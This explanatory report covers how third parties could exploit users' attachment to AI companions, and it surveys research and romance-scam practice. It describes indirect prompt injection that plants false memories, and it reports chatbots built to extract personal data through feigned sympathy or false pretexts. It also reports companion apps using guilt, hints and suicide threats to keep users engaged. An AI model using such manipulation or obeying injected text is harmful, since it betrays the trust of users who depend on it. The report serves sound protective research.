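# How third parties can exploit a user's attachment to an AI assistant

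## What attachment to an assistant is and how a third party can reach it

An AI assistant is a system that converses with a user over time. Some companies sell theirs as a general tool, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Others sell a companion, an assistant with a lasting character that people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Users can become attached to either kind, and a person who takes control of the assistant or impersonates it inherits the user's trust in it.

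In a hypothetical case, a user has talked to the same AI companion most evenings for two years about a divorce, a sick parent and worries about their savings. One week the companion starts to mention an investment platform that might ease the worry about money. A third party, meaning anyone other than the user and the deployer (the company that runs the companion), has altered the companion from outside. It still has the same name, makes the same jokes and remembers the divorce. The user moves the savings to the platform, although they would have deleted the same advice from a stranger.

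### Attachment and ordinary trust

Attachment to an assistant is an emotional bond in which the user seeks comfort from the assistant and feels distress at losing it. Psychologists first used the idea to describe the tie between infants and their caregivers, and later extended it to adult partners, pets and celebrities. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, lists four markers of attachment: staying close to the attachment figure (proximity maintenance), suffering when it is gone (separation distress), turning to it when upset (safe haven) and drawing confidence from it to do other things (secure base). De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four, but concedes that the evidence for the secure base is the most tentative. Safe haven and separation distress probably matter most to a third party, because the first brings the user back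 when they are vulnerable and the second makes them slow to end the relationship.

Ordinary trust in a tool is a judgment about how well it performs. A driver trusts a navigation app because it has usually been right, and switches when a better one comes along. Respondents to *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in the United States, described both this kind of trust and attachment. One wrote, "I would drop the AI tool I use now for a better one", and expected to feel nothing about it. Another wrote, "AI is my only real buddy that won't betray me."

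*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) turns this difference into a test. If a matched stranger could take the partner's place without consequence, the partner is not an attachment figure. Researchers must first show that the bond is selective in this way, then put the person under stress or uncertainty and observe whether this particular partner helps. Most of the evidence on assistants comes from users' self-reports, and hardly any of it meets this standard.

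Product updates have provided a rough substitute for the test, because they replace a familiar assistant with a somewhat different one. De Freitas describes research with several colleagues on Reddit posts from the time of two such updates: the companion app Replika's removal of erotic roleplay, and OpenAI's move from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Both changes angered users, but Replika's users expressed more sadness and wrote more often of having lost the companion's persona. On both services, people who had described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to long for the old version. The same researchers asked Replika users to imagine losing their companion or some other favorite thing, such as an app, a car or a game character. The users expected about as much disappointment in each case, but they expected to mourn the companion more than any other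 technology, and only the loss of a pet ranked higher.

Replika users also felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users in a similar study placed the assistant below every human relationship. In *I tell him everything that I do*, Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues found similarly intense attachment in 111 Reddit posts and their comments. Replika users wrote about their chatbot as they might about a partner or close friend, and described feeling betrayed or abandoned when an update changed it. The posts are good evidence that such bonds exist, but people who post about their companion on Reddit are presumably among the most attached, so the posts are poor evidence of how common these bonds are.

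An assistant can also evoke some of this in people who did not choose it as a companion. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment that varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its users and followed those users for a month. It measured separation distress as sadness at the end of a conversation. The relationship-seeking versions raised this distress by about 6 percentage points, and a moderate setting had the largest effect on attachment. Distress also rose by almost 2 points a week across all the conditions. Sadness at a goodbye is much milder than grief at a loss, but the weekly rise suggests that time alone contributes to the distress.

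Attachment is selective, so a user who wants one particular companion would refuse a stranger. This protects the user only if they can tell that something has changed. Replika's users could tell because their companions behaved differently. A third party who keeps the companion's name, manner and shared history in place gives the user much less to notice.

### How many people this concerns

Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend heavily on the question asked. Elon's survey of May 2026 classed 27% of US adults who use the internet as "AI companion users", but its definition was broad and included anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven personal purposes. The most common purpose was amusement, at 66% of the group. Only 20% had turned to AI for company when lonely, and 9% had used it for romantic chat.

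The full tables by Rainie and Husser (2026), who directed the survey, allow a narrower estimate. Among companion users, 38% agreed that they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with AI, or about one in ten US adults online. Asked about losing the chance to discuss personal matters with AI, 24% said they would miss it a lot. 41% had used AI to explore questions about their finances, so many users would already expect to talk about money when the investment advice in the invented case came up.

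The Pew Research Center asked more directly in a February 2026 survey. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of US adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. The share who use them for emotional support is twice as high among adults under 30, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Pew's 4% is close to the lonely fifth in Elon's survey, which is roughly 5% of adults online, so the two surveys differ less than it seems from their headline numbers.

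Younger people report more companion use. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, of whom 33% had used AI as a companion. In most of those countries, they tended to rate the relationship as middling. Almost half of the Australians with an AI friend called the relationship high quality, compared with 12% of the Poles. The gap between use and attachment is even wider among American children. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) reports a survey of 9- to 17-year-olds in which 65% had used AI in their free time, but only 4% named ChatGPT as the one platform they could not live without.

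All of these numbers may date quickly. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman, 2026) reports that the share of US adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, based on polling by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos. The level is uncertain, since Pew Research Center (2026) found that about a quarter of Americans were already using chatbots daily in February. The rise is better supported because both figures come from the same polling series.

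Most of these people are not on companion apps. Of Elon's companion users, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI, the best-known service for talking to invented characters. Companion apps are still large. De Freitas gives Character.AI 28 million active users and Replika 2.5 million. A third party would find strong bonds more readily on a companion app, but would find more people among the users of general assistants.

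### What security researchers have examined

*Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem* (Brigham, Qin and Kohno, 2026) is the broadest security study of companion apps so far. In October 2025, the researchers searched Apple's and Google's app stores for "AI Companion", "AI Girlfriend" and "AI Boyfriend", and found 489 separate apps after sorting the results and removing duplicates. They installed 30 of them: the ten with the most reviews, ten drawn at random from the rest of the top tenth, and ten from the remaining apps. In each app, they created an account and, where possible, a companion, sent the same nine scripted messages, and tried to delete what they had created.

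Brigham and colleagues' threat model, their list of who might harm whom, covers two cases. The app may harm its user, by design or through carelessness, or a malicious user may use the app to harm someone who does not use it, for instance by making sexual images from that person's photograph. Neither case covers an outsider who hijacks an existing relationship to harm the user. The researchers explicitly exclude the security of the companies' servers and weaknesses in the models, and they leave the combination of model weaknesses with emotional manipulation and lasting relationships to future work. They also exclude general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, where most of Elon's companion users are. The hijacked relationship therefore remains largely unstudied as a problem in its own right, and the evidence on it is scattered across work on fraud, account security and attacks on language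 models.

The first entry in that threat model, harm by the app, includes deployers manipulating attached users for profit, which some do. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional pressure when a user tried to leave, such as a guilt appeal from a companion that claimed to exist only for that user. The tactics kept people in a general-population sample engaged for longer. This practice is separate from third-party exploitation, though the two are easy to confuse. It concerns how a company treats its own customers, and its remedies lie in design rules and consumer law.

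De Freitas explains the tactics by a second motive, the user's wish to care for someone who seems to be in need, and predicts that the tactics should work better on more attached users. If that is right, a third party who controls the companion could use the same appeal to ask for money. The prediction has not yet been tested directly.

### The six parts of an assistant

A companion seems like a single character to its user, but it is made of parts, and different people can reach each one.

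| Part | What it is | Who could alter or copy it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network that generates the replies | The deployer or its model supplier can replace it, and anyone with access to the same model can build a similar assistant. |
| Persona | The name, character and manner, usually set by written instructions to the model | The character's author decides how it behaves, and anyone who has talked to it enough can imitate it. |
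| Persistent memory | Facts and preferences about the user that the assistant stores and brings into later conversations | Someone logged in to the account may be able to edit it, and an outsider may be able to plant an entry through text that the assistant reads. |
| Account | The login that ties conversations, memory and payments to one user | A thief can take it over with a stolen password, a stolen session or a trick on account recovery. |
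| Voice | The synthetic speech in which the assistant talks | Anyone with a good enough recording can try to make a voice clone, synthetic speech that sounds like the original. |
| App | The software and service through which the user reaches everything else | A developer can publish a lookalike, and a company that buys the service gains control of the original. |

Some of these openings are ordinary product features. Of the 30 apps that Brigham and colleagues tried, 16 let users create companions and share them publicly, so their users may be confiding in a character that a stranger wrote. Nine ranked companions or their creators on leaderboards, which gives a popular author a large audience. Fifteen accepted an uploaded picture for the companion's profile, and three let users upload or clone a voice. On one app, the researchers found a companion with the real name and picture of a social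 media influencer.

What a third party gains depends on which part they reach. Taking over the account gives them nearly everything, including the history that makes the companion convincing, but the user may notice a strange login or a conversation they never had. Planting a false memory gives far less control, but the user is still talking to the real assistant in the real app, so there is no impostor to spot. Someone who copies only the persona or the voice gets a companion that sounds right but knows nothing about the last two years, unless they have also obtained the conversations. In the invented case, any of these routes could have produced the same recommendation, and the user would have had trouble telling which one did.

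### Manipulating the person and manipulating the machine

One of two techniques that recur across these routes is social engineering, which means manipulating a person, rather than their machine, to get information, money or access. For example, a caller claims to work in a bank's fraud department, warns of a suspicious payment and asks for the code that has just arrived by text message. The bank's systems work as designed, but the customer gives the code away. The caller's main task is to seem, for a few minutes, like someone the customer has reason to obey. A third party who controls an attached user's assistant can skip most of that task because the user already trusts the assistant.

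Indirect prompt injection is an attack on the assistant itself. A language model receives its deployer's instructions, its user's messages and any documents it has to read all as text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from material it should only process. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in a web page, an email or a file. When a user asks the assistant to summarize the page, the assistant also reads the hidden instructions and may follow them. The attack is "indirect" because the attacker never types anything to the assistant; the user, or the assistant at the user's request, fetches the harmful text. The consequences depend on the assistant's permissions. An assistant that can only write a summary may produce a misleading one, one that can send email may leak information, and one with persistent memory may store a falsehood that affects its answers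 weeks later.

Deceiving the software can be the first step in social engineering of the user. For example, an outsider plants an instruction in a page, and a companion assistant stores it as a fact about a promising investment. When the user later asks for advice, the assistant passes it on in its usual affectionate manner, and the outsider doesn't have to be present.

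## How attachment changes what users disclose and do

In the invented example, the user moved the savings because the advice came from a companion they had confided in for two years. The example assumes that a bond with a machine makes a person easier to exploit, which is plausible, but researchers have mostly tested the narrower question of whether a machine can get people who have only just met it to reveal or do things by being pleasant.

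### Early experiments with robots

In *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Booth and colleagues placed a robot outside a locked student dormitory and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone did so, but 10 of 14 groups did. When the robot posed as a delivery robot for a fictional food company, 16 of 21 people on their own let it in. A believable reason for being at the door was enough, even though none of them had any relationship with the robot.

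*Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction* (2018), by Aroyo and colleagues, describes a treasure hunt that participants played with iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. The robot asked them personal questions, offered help with the search and finally suggested that they gamble their winnings. Participants tended to warm to the robot, answer its questions, follow its suggestions and take the bet. They spent only one session with the robot, which was also their guide to the game, so they may have complied as much because it was the guide as because they had come to like it.

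### Chatbots built to collect personal information

Written instructions alone can make a chatbot try to get personal information from users. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) built twelve chatbots by combining three open models with four sets of instructions. They randomly assigned 502 people to chat with one of the twelve about anything they liked. Participants knew only that the researchers wanted their opinion of a chatbot. They learned the real purpose afterwards and could then withdraw their data.

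The attacker in this trial controlled only the chatbot's instructions, much like a stranger who publishes a character on a companion app. The benign chatbot had no instruction to ask for personal information. The direct chatbot asked for it openly at every turn. The user-benefit chatbot answered the user's request, then asked. The reciprocal chatbot did the same but added sympathy, validation, short stories about other people's experiences and assurances of confidentiality.

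| Chatbot | Personal information obtained | How participants judged it | Share of the 40 people confirmed to have given false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Almost none | Trusted, low privacy risk | 7.5% |
| Direct | The most, level with user-benefit | Less trusted than the benign and reciprocal chatbots, high risk | 40% |
| User-benefit | The most, level with direct | Less trusted than the benign chatbot, high risk | 42.5% |
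| Reciprocal | Less than direct or user-benefit, but clearly more than benign | Trusted as much as the benign chatbot, lower risk than direct or user-benefit | 10% |

Zhan and colleagues show the number of items disclosed per conversation in a chart, which supports a ranking of the chatbots but not exact amounts. Over 90% of people who used the malicious chatbots disclosed something. The researchers also offered 50 other people a web form that promised a more personalized chat in return for personal details, and only 12 (24%) filled in any of it. Conversation seems to account for much of the difference. On the largest model, people answered 88% of the reciprocal chatbot's personal questions and 84% of the user-benefit chatbot's.

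The reciprocal chatbot escaped suspicion even though it asked questions about as often as the other two malicious versions. Its questions followed from what the person had just said, whereas the other two tended to change the subject. When one participant wanted advice about leaving a badly paid job, the user-benefit chatbot asked for a name and age. The participant had expected questions about skills and had to repeat the request. People expressed discomfort in about a third of the conversations with the direct chatbot and a fifth of those with the user-benefit one. Nobody reported any with the reciprocal chatbot, and one user compared it to chatting with a friend on a messaging app. Its weakest feature was its stories about other people, which a few participants found inauthentic coming from a machine.

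Sympathy therefore led to less suspicion and more honest answers, though not to the most disclosure. The last column of the table is based on comparing what people told the chatbot with the details they had already given the recruitment platform. Four out of five of the confirmed liars had been talking to the direct or user-benefit version. A thief who wants to impersonate someone, or to come back the next day for more, would probably prefer a few true facts to many invented ones.

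Most of what participants disclosed was mild. Age, hobbies and country came up most often, and health and income came up less. The study was also a single session run by a university, which participants may have trusted more than they would trust an unknown app. But the models were open ones that are now well behind the best. The largest extracted the most information, while the smallest often stopped asking after two or three exchanges, so a current model given the same instructions would probably extract more.

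### Adapting the approach to the user

The chatbots in that trial kept to one approach and accepted whatever information people offered. *Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that adapts to the user and can pursue a particular kind of information. Before each reply, it estimates from the conversation how willing the user is to disclose and how precisely they tend to answer. It then picks one of four approaches: moving gradually from a harmless subject to a sensitive one, making a wrong assumption that the user will want to correct, appealing to what other people do, or giving a false reason for needing the information. Finally, it rewrites the reply so the user is less likely to notice the tactic.

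The researchers tested the system on 84 people, mostly Chinese university students, who had nine conversations each. The adaptive version obtained the targeted kind of information in 73.3% of conversations, compared with 32.7% for a baseline that had the same goal and disguise but used none of the four approaches. Using a single approach throughout worked 46.2% to 63.3% of the time, and the false reason worked best. Choosing an approach at random at each turn worked 56.8% of the time.

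The size of the improvement is less certain than these figures suggest. Zhang and colleagues' headline increase of 205.4% comes from a different pair of numbers, 61.7% against a baseline of 20.2%, and they do not explain why the two baselines differ. The strategies did better than the baseline in both sets, but the increase is much smaller in the first, where the six strategies average about 57%, roughly a 75% increase over that set's baseline.

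The researchers also counted disclosures without checking whether they were true. This matters because some people who seemed to comply in the earlier trial were making things up. Most worryingly, when the system tried to get information that people use to prove their identity, it succeeded in 43.7% of conversations, though some of those answers may have been false. It got no such information in conversations where it had no particular target.

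Users rated the adaptive chatbot about as trustworthy as the baseline when it had a target, and more trustworthy when it had none. One participant found the chatbot hard to refuse because it seemed so enthusiastic. Another gave it a phone number in return for study reminders that did not exist. A third, who had been getting on well with the chatbot, refused to give it a work password because company policy already forbade it.

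Conversations about daily life were the hardest to steer towards a chosen kind of information. They yielded 0.54 targeted items on average, compared with 0.89 in conversations about studying. Users disclose plenty in the personal conversations that companions are meant for, but not necessarily the fact that an attacker wants.

### Companions that resist a goodbye

Disclosing a hobby carries very little risk for the user. People who have already decided to leave a conversation provide somewhat better evidence that emotional appeals can change behavior. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 1,200 farewells to six popular companion apps, 200 to each, after four exchanges of ordinary conversation. Five of the apps replied manipulatively to 37.4% of the farewells they received, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth,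 a wellness app called Flourish, never did, so the share across all six was about 31%.

The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", but OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the chats with real apps, and the researchers supplied the goodbyes. The abstract also mentions four experiments, while the paper describes the audit and three experiments.

In the first experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. On average, people who got the neutral reply sent 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the companion hinted that it had one more thing to say, they sent 3.6 more messages and stayed for 98 seconds. When it pleaded that it existed only for the user and needed them, they sent 0.93 more messages and stayed for 42 seconds.

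Users' questionnaire answers linked the extra messages to curiosity, mainly after the hint, and to anger at the manipulative replies. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why they stayed. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that about three-quarters of the users repeated that they were leaving. About 43% were polite about it, and a few kept reassuring the companion, so ordinary politeness seems to have kept some people talking.

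The second experiment is the most relevant to attachment. In it, 1,160 people chatted for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye, and the hint worked equally well after both. The result doesn't support the idea that more time together makes people easier to manipulate, although ten extra minutes is hardly enough to build a relationship, and an appeal to curiosity may not need one.

In the third study, 1,137 people read the exchange rather than taking part in it. The needy and coercive replies made them more inclined to quit the app, criticize it to others and hold the company liable. The hint, which had been the most effective reply in the live chats, did not differ from a neutral goodbye on any of these measures. As with the reciprocal chatbot, the effective approach was also the one people found easiest to accept. However, the hint prolonged chats by only about a minute and a half,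 which is a much smaller effect than getting someone to hand over their savings.

### Seeking comfort and feeling responsible

Guilt may have failed in that experiment because participants didn't feel responsible for a companion they had met only 15 minutes earlier. A longer relationship could strengthen both responsibility and attachment. De Freitas distinguishes the motive to seek comfort, which comes from the user's own distress, from the motive to provide it, which comes from the companion's apparent distress. If a companion engages both motives, a user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and abandons someone who seems to need help.

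A third party could exploit the user's desire for comfort and sense of responsibility in different ways. A user seeking comfort arrives upset, explains what is wrong and hopes to hear what to do. Whoever controls the companion can collect the explanation, or mix bad advice with the reassurance, without making an obvious request. The investment tip in the invented case works this way. To exploit the user's sense of responsibility, the third party would have to make the companion appear to be in trouble, such as by having it ask for money to avoid deletion or beg the user to keep a secret. That appeal could be powerful, but it is also easier for the user or monitoring software to detect as a demand. None of the experiments described here tested either scheme on attached users, so both remain hypothetical.

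Interviews suggest that users can feel responsible for an AI companion. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved him, and she kept swearing that she did. When a man mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion replied that it was afraid he would stop talking to it, and he began asking what was worrying it. When another woman tried to break up with a possessive companion, it threatened suicide. Her companion was a user-generated character from a book she had not read, so she could not have known what its author had put into it.

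In the same interviews, comfort sometimes turned into trust. One participant's companion told her that giving up when things got difficult was a way of protecting herself, and she came to trust it more and ask for its judgment more often. Another was traveling alone when her companion recommended a restaurant it claimed to remember from a business trip. She knew the story was invented, but she later found the restaurant, and she felt less lonely. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) argues that people may respond to a machine as if it had a mind even when they know it is a machine, and she seems to be an example.

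These 16 people described an obligation that the participants in the farewell experiment apparently did not feel. This could be because most of their relationships with their companions had lasted for months, or because Chen and Hiniker recruited from online communities and approached some people who had already posted about their companions. The companions were behaving as the apps or the characters' creators had made them, and no thief or scammer had taken them over.

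Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by testing De Freitas's prediction about more attached users. They would first increase people's attachment through personalization, repeated conversations or mutual self-disclosure, then measure whether appeals for care kept those people talking longer. The theory also suggests that some groups may be more vulnerable, including older people who have lost the relatives or pets they used to look after.

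### What a longer relationship adds

No published study appears to have built up attachment in this way and then made a harmful request. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* comes closest, with a month-long trial of 2,028 British adults. It measured distress at parting and also reliance, a scale covering wanting to discuss problems with the AI, acting on its advice and using its information. The relationship-seeking models raised reliance by only 2.7 points out of 100 and comfort with disclosing personal information by 2.5, less than half their effect on distress. If attachment does make people more compliant, the effect after a month seems to be small.

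The topic of conversation mattered more. The trial also assigned people to talk about either emotional matters or politics, and the emotional conversations raised reliance by 8.6 points and comfort with disclosure by 6.7. The gap in reliance grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, and the gap in comfort with disclosure grew from 4.2 to 9.3. This is the best experimental evidence so far that time strengthens the effect. The results also suggest that a fairly plain assistant could gain influence over someone who regularly talks to it about their troubles, which would extend the concern to general assistants.

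Participants in the trial were comfortable disclosing to every version of the model, with an average score of 68 out of 100, so an attacker may not need much attachment to learn personal information from users. Giving the model access to earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes. Even without that access, participants rated the relationship-seeking models 13 points higher on how personalized they felt. An impostor with a warm manner and no history with the user might therefore seem to know them better than it does, at least if they don't ask about the past.

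Studies of persuasion and advice give the inference modest support. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared an empathetic exercise coach with a plainer one over several weeks. People with the empathetic coach tended to walk more, trust it more and intend to follow its advice, but empathy had no strong effect on most of their ratings. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki, 2025), people discussed an issue with two AI agents, one that argued a case and one that came to agree with it. Participants' attitudes shifted most when the three had started with an icebreaker. A friendly manner or start seems to have helped in both studies, but neither tested whether people would act against their own interest.

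Surveys of existing users could not show on their own that attachment makes people follow a companion's advice, because trusting people may be more likely both to become attached and to follow advice. In a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, summarized in *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), people who began with more trust in the chatbot, and more attraction to it, became more dependent on it.

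### What would count against the inference

The argument that third parties can exploit attachment combines two findings with an assumption. The findings are that friendly machines can get strangers to disclose things and stay a little longer, and that months of use can produce real bonds. The assumption is that the bond multiplies the effect of friendliness. A week-long comparison of AI and human scammers comes closer to testing this than a single chat does, but a week is much shorter than the two years in the hypothetical case.

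A proper test would give people with similar initial levels of trust an assistant for several months, then have an assistant ask them for something costly but safe, such as part of their payment for taking part. Half would get the request from their own assistant and half from a new, equally warm one. If both groups complied at the same rate, attachment would add nothing to the effect of a warm manner. Two other results would count against the inference that attachment increases compliance: more attached people complying no more than the rest, or the assistant's pleas for help being no more persuasive to them than to people new to it.

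Attachment could even protect users, since someone who knows a companion well may notice when it acts out of character, as Replika users did after an update. If long-standing users refused out-of-character requests more often than new users did, the danger would depend more on how well a third party imitated the companion than on how attached the user was.

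## How romance scams turn trust into money

Romance scammers pretend to love or befriend people online to take their money. They build up a long attachment and then ask for something costly, which no researcher has done. Some invent an emergency and ask the victim to pay for it. Others spend weeks building a close relationship and then steer the victim into a fake investment. This second kind is called romance baiting, or often "pig butchering", a name that some researchers avoid because it demeans the victims.

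The success of romance scammers shows how a stranger can turn a long-distance relationship, conducted mostly in text, into payments. It is not direct evidence about AI companions, because the scammers pose as humans.

### The stages of a scam

Whitty (2013), in *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, interviewed 20 victims of online dating scams, usually for three to five hours each. Sixteen had lost money, from £300 to £240,000. The other four had believed in the fake partner but never paid. Whitty drew a model of seven stages from their accounts. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, use a shorter scheme for romance-baiting scams: Hook (first contact), Line (building trust) and Sinker (taking the money). The two schemes match up roughly like this:

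| Gressel and colleagues | Whitty | What the scammer does | Why the victim goes along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook | Hoping for an ideal partner; seeing the ideal profile | Contacts many people and drops those who seem poor or skeptical | The victim wants company, and the profile seems to suit them. |
| Line | Grooming | Talks to the victim every day, shares invented confidences and learns about their life and money | The victim feels understood and comes to depend on the messages. |
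| Sinker | The sting; continuation | Invents a crisis or offers an investment, then finds reasons for more payments | The victim wants to help, to keep the relationship or to make money, and has already paid once. |
| No equivalent | Sexual abuse (in a few cases); repeat victimization | Obtains sexual recordings, or returns with a new story | The victim still hopes to recover the relationship or the money. |

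All of Whitty's interviewees were already hoping to meet someone, so the profile used in the Hook did not have to be dazzling. Male profiles often described a widowed professional with a child, which made the suitor seem both respectable and in need of sympathy. In the romance-baiting operations that Gressel and colleagues studied, workers use the first few conversations to find out a person's age, job, family situation and investment experience, and their team then decides whether to continue. They also move promising targets to an encrypted messaging app, where the dating site's protections don't apply.

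The Line stage takes the most time. Most people who meet on a dating site try to see each other within weeks, but a scammer who claims to live abroad can put this off for months. Whitty applies communication researcher Joseph Walther's theory that text can make a relationship more intimate than meeting in person would. The sender shows only their best side, and the reader fills in the rest with what they hope for. Victims reread old messages and told the scammer things they had never told a former partner. One woman, whom Whitty calls Judy, talked to hers for about two hours every night and worried whenever he went quiet. Her account resembles what De Freitas describes in users of AI companions, who treat the AI as a safe haven and feel distress when separated from it.

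Scammers also use this time to prepare the request for money. Compound workers pose as wealthy, self-made people and gradually reveal a supposed skill at investing. Another of Whitty's interviewees, Fiona, told her suitor how much money she had and that she dreamed of living in France. After about a month he announced a crisis, and she sent more than £90,000 over a single weekend.

Most of the scammers in Whitty's study began the Sinker stage with a small request, because people who agree once tend to agree again. Others began with an emergency that left the victim no time to check the story. If the victim refused a large sum, the scammer might ask for a smaller one, which seemed reasonable by comparison. In the investment version, scammers show the victim impressive profits on a fake trading platform and often allow a small withdrawal to make the platform look real. When the victim tries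 to withdraw more, they demand taxes and fees.

Victims keep paying partly because they have already paid so much. Whitty adds an explanation from gambling research, the near-win. A slot machine that almost lines up encourages another try, and so does a partner who supposedly had a plane ticket but was in an accident on the way to the airport. Many victims asked for proof and received forged boarding passes and official letters. When something still did not fit, they tended to explain it away, and most dismissed a friend or relative who told them it was a scam.

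Trust in the scammer also spread to people the scammer introduced. One woman talked so often with a "diplomat" who was supposedly handling her partner's luggage that she felt close to him too, and missed him afterwards. An AI companion controlled by a third party might similarly lead a user to trust an outside adviser or a trading platform, without asking for money itself.

One man in the interviews turned down a scammer who asked for money after two weeks, while continuing to believe in another who had waited more than a year to ask. Whitty concludes that better grooming makes people more likely to fall for the scam. That is plausible, but it rests on victims' recollections. Few of the interviewees had refused to pay, so the sample cannot show how often months of attention fail to produce any money.

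### How much victims report losing

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 23,159 complaints about confidence and romance fraud in 2025, with losses of $929 million, according to the bureau's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). People aged 60 or over filed 44% of the complaints and reported 63% of the losses. The category also includes calls from people pretending to be a relative in trouble, so not all of these complaints involve romance.

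Most of the money lost to romance-baiting is probably recorded in a different category, cryptocurrency investment fraud. The FBI recorded 61,559 complaints and $7.2 billion in losses in that category, 25% more than in 2024, and describes a long deception that often starts on a dating app or with a text message and ends on a fake trading platform. Some of those victims joined an investment group or answered an advertisement and never had a close relationship with a scammer, so $7.2 billion is better read as an upper limit on the category's romance-baiting losses than as an estimate.

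The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, keeps a separate count, in which reported romance scam losses rose 22% in 2025 to $1.48 billion (FTC, 2026). The FTC's alert prints "million", which must be a mistake, because Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* gives the agency's total for the first nine months alone as more than $1.16 billion. The alert also gives a loss of $2,020 per person, evidently a median. In the third quarter, about 11,200 people reported losing $398 million. The average loss was roughly $35,500 but the median was $2,218, so a minority of victims lost most of the money.

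The two agencies' totals should not be added together, because some victims may appear in both. The FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Both totals are also probably far too low. The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher than in 2020* (2026) cites a study in which only 4.8% of fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organization that handles consumer complaints. The FTC also collected no reports during the 2025 government shutdown.

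Nearly 60% of the people who told the FTC that they had lost money to a romance scam first met the scammer on social media. The scammers often tailored their approach to the victim's profile, then either invented a crisis or casually offered investment advice. The crisis exploits the victim's sense of responsibility, while the advice exploits their wish for comfort and guidance.

The FBI links only $19 million, or about 2%, of the losses from confidence and romance scams to AI. But victims can report AI only if they notice it, and people who work in the scams describe using it every day.

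### Inside the scam compounds

Many romance-baiting scams are run from guarded compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines, where criminal syndicates force trafficked people to work. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and the other 30 included team leaders, managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers also interviewed five victims from a Chinese support group.

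The researchers mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans sketched by survivors and staffing figures confirmed by human resources employees. There, 87% of the staff worked on the Hook and Line stages. The other 13% ran the Sinker stage and also handled strategy, money laundering and technical systems. The paper's abstract presents the 87% as a share of scam labor in general, although it comes from this one division.

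The insiders also described a practice directly relevant to hijacked companions. Once a worker has won a victim's trust, they hand the conversation to a senior colleague, who takes the money. Of the 145 insiders, 127 reported systematic handovers like this. To the victim, it seems to be the same person throughout. Most victims probably don't notice the change, since syndicates would hardly have made handovers standard practice if they did.

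Handoffs between romance scammers are the strongest real-world evidence that trust can survive a change of operator. The parallel with a hijacked AI companion is limited because both scammers belong to the same organization, and the first can prepare the victim for the second. A thief who takes over a companion gets no such help from the deployer, though the stored conversations might substitute for it.

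All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI from late 2024 on said their operation used ChatGPT. Workers used it in their daily work to translate, adjust the tone of their messages and draft replies from a victim's chat history. Fewer than 35% of the insiders described more ambitious trials, such as one worker using AI to handle several victims at once. The researchers heard of no operation that had automated the whole Line stage. The insiders said cost was the main obstacle, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to the models. The researchers expect falling prices to remove that obstacle.

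### A week with an AI and a human partner

Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI could handle the Line stage alone. They recruited volunteers for what they described as a study of online relationships. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training, and the other was an AI. The volunteers thought both were people. Of the 32 who enrolled, 22 finished.

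The AI partner ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with OpenAI's GPT-4o for summaries and as a backup. A language model on its own would have answered instantly in long, polished paragraphs, revealing that it was an AI. The researchers therefore added software that split its replies into short messages, inserted typos and delays, and restarted the conversation after a long silence. The software also summarized each day's chat so that the AI could refer back to it.

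Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the relationship platonic. The AI opened with light conversation and moved on to more personal subjects. On the fourth day it pretended to be ill, and on the fifth it mentioned helping a friend improve a productivity app. On the last day it asked the volunteer to download and review the app. The human partner made a similar request about a puzzle app, and both apps were harmless.

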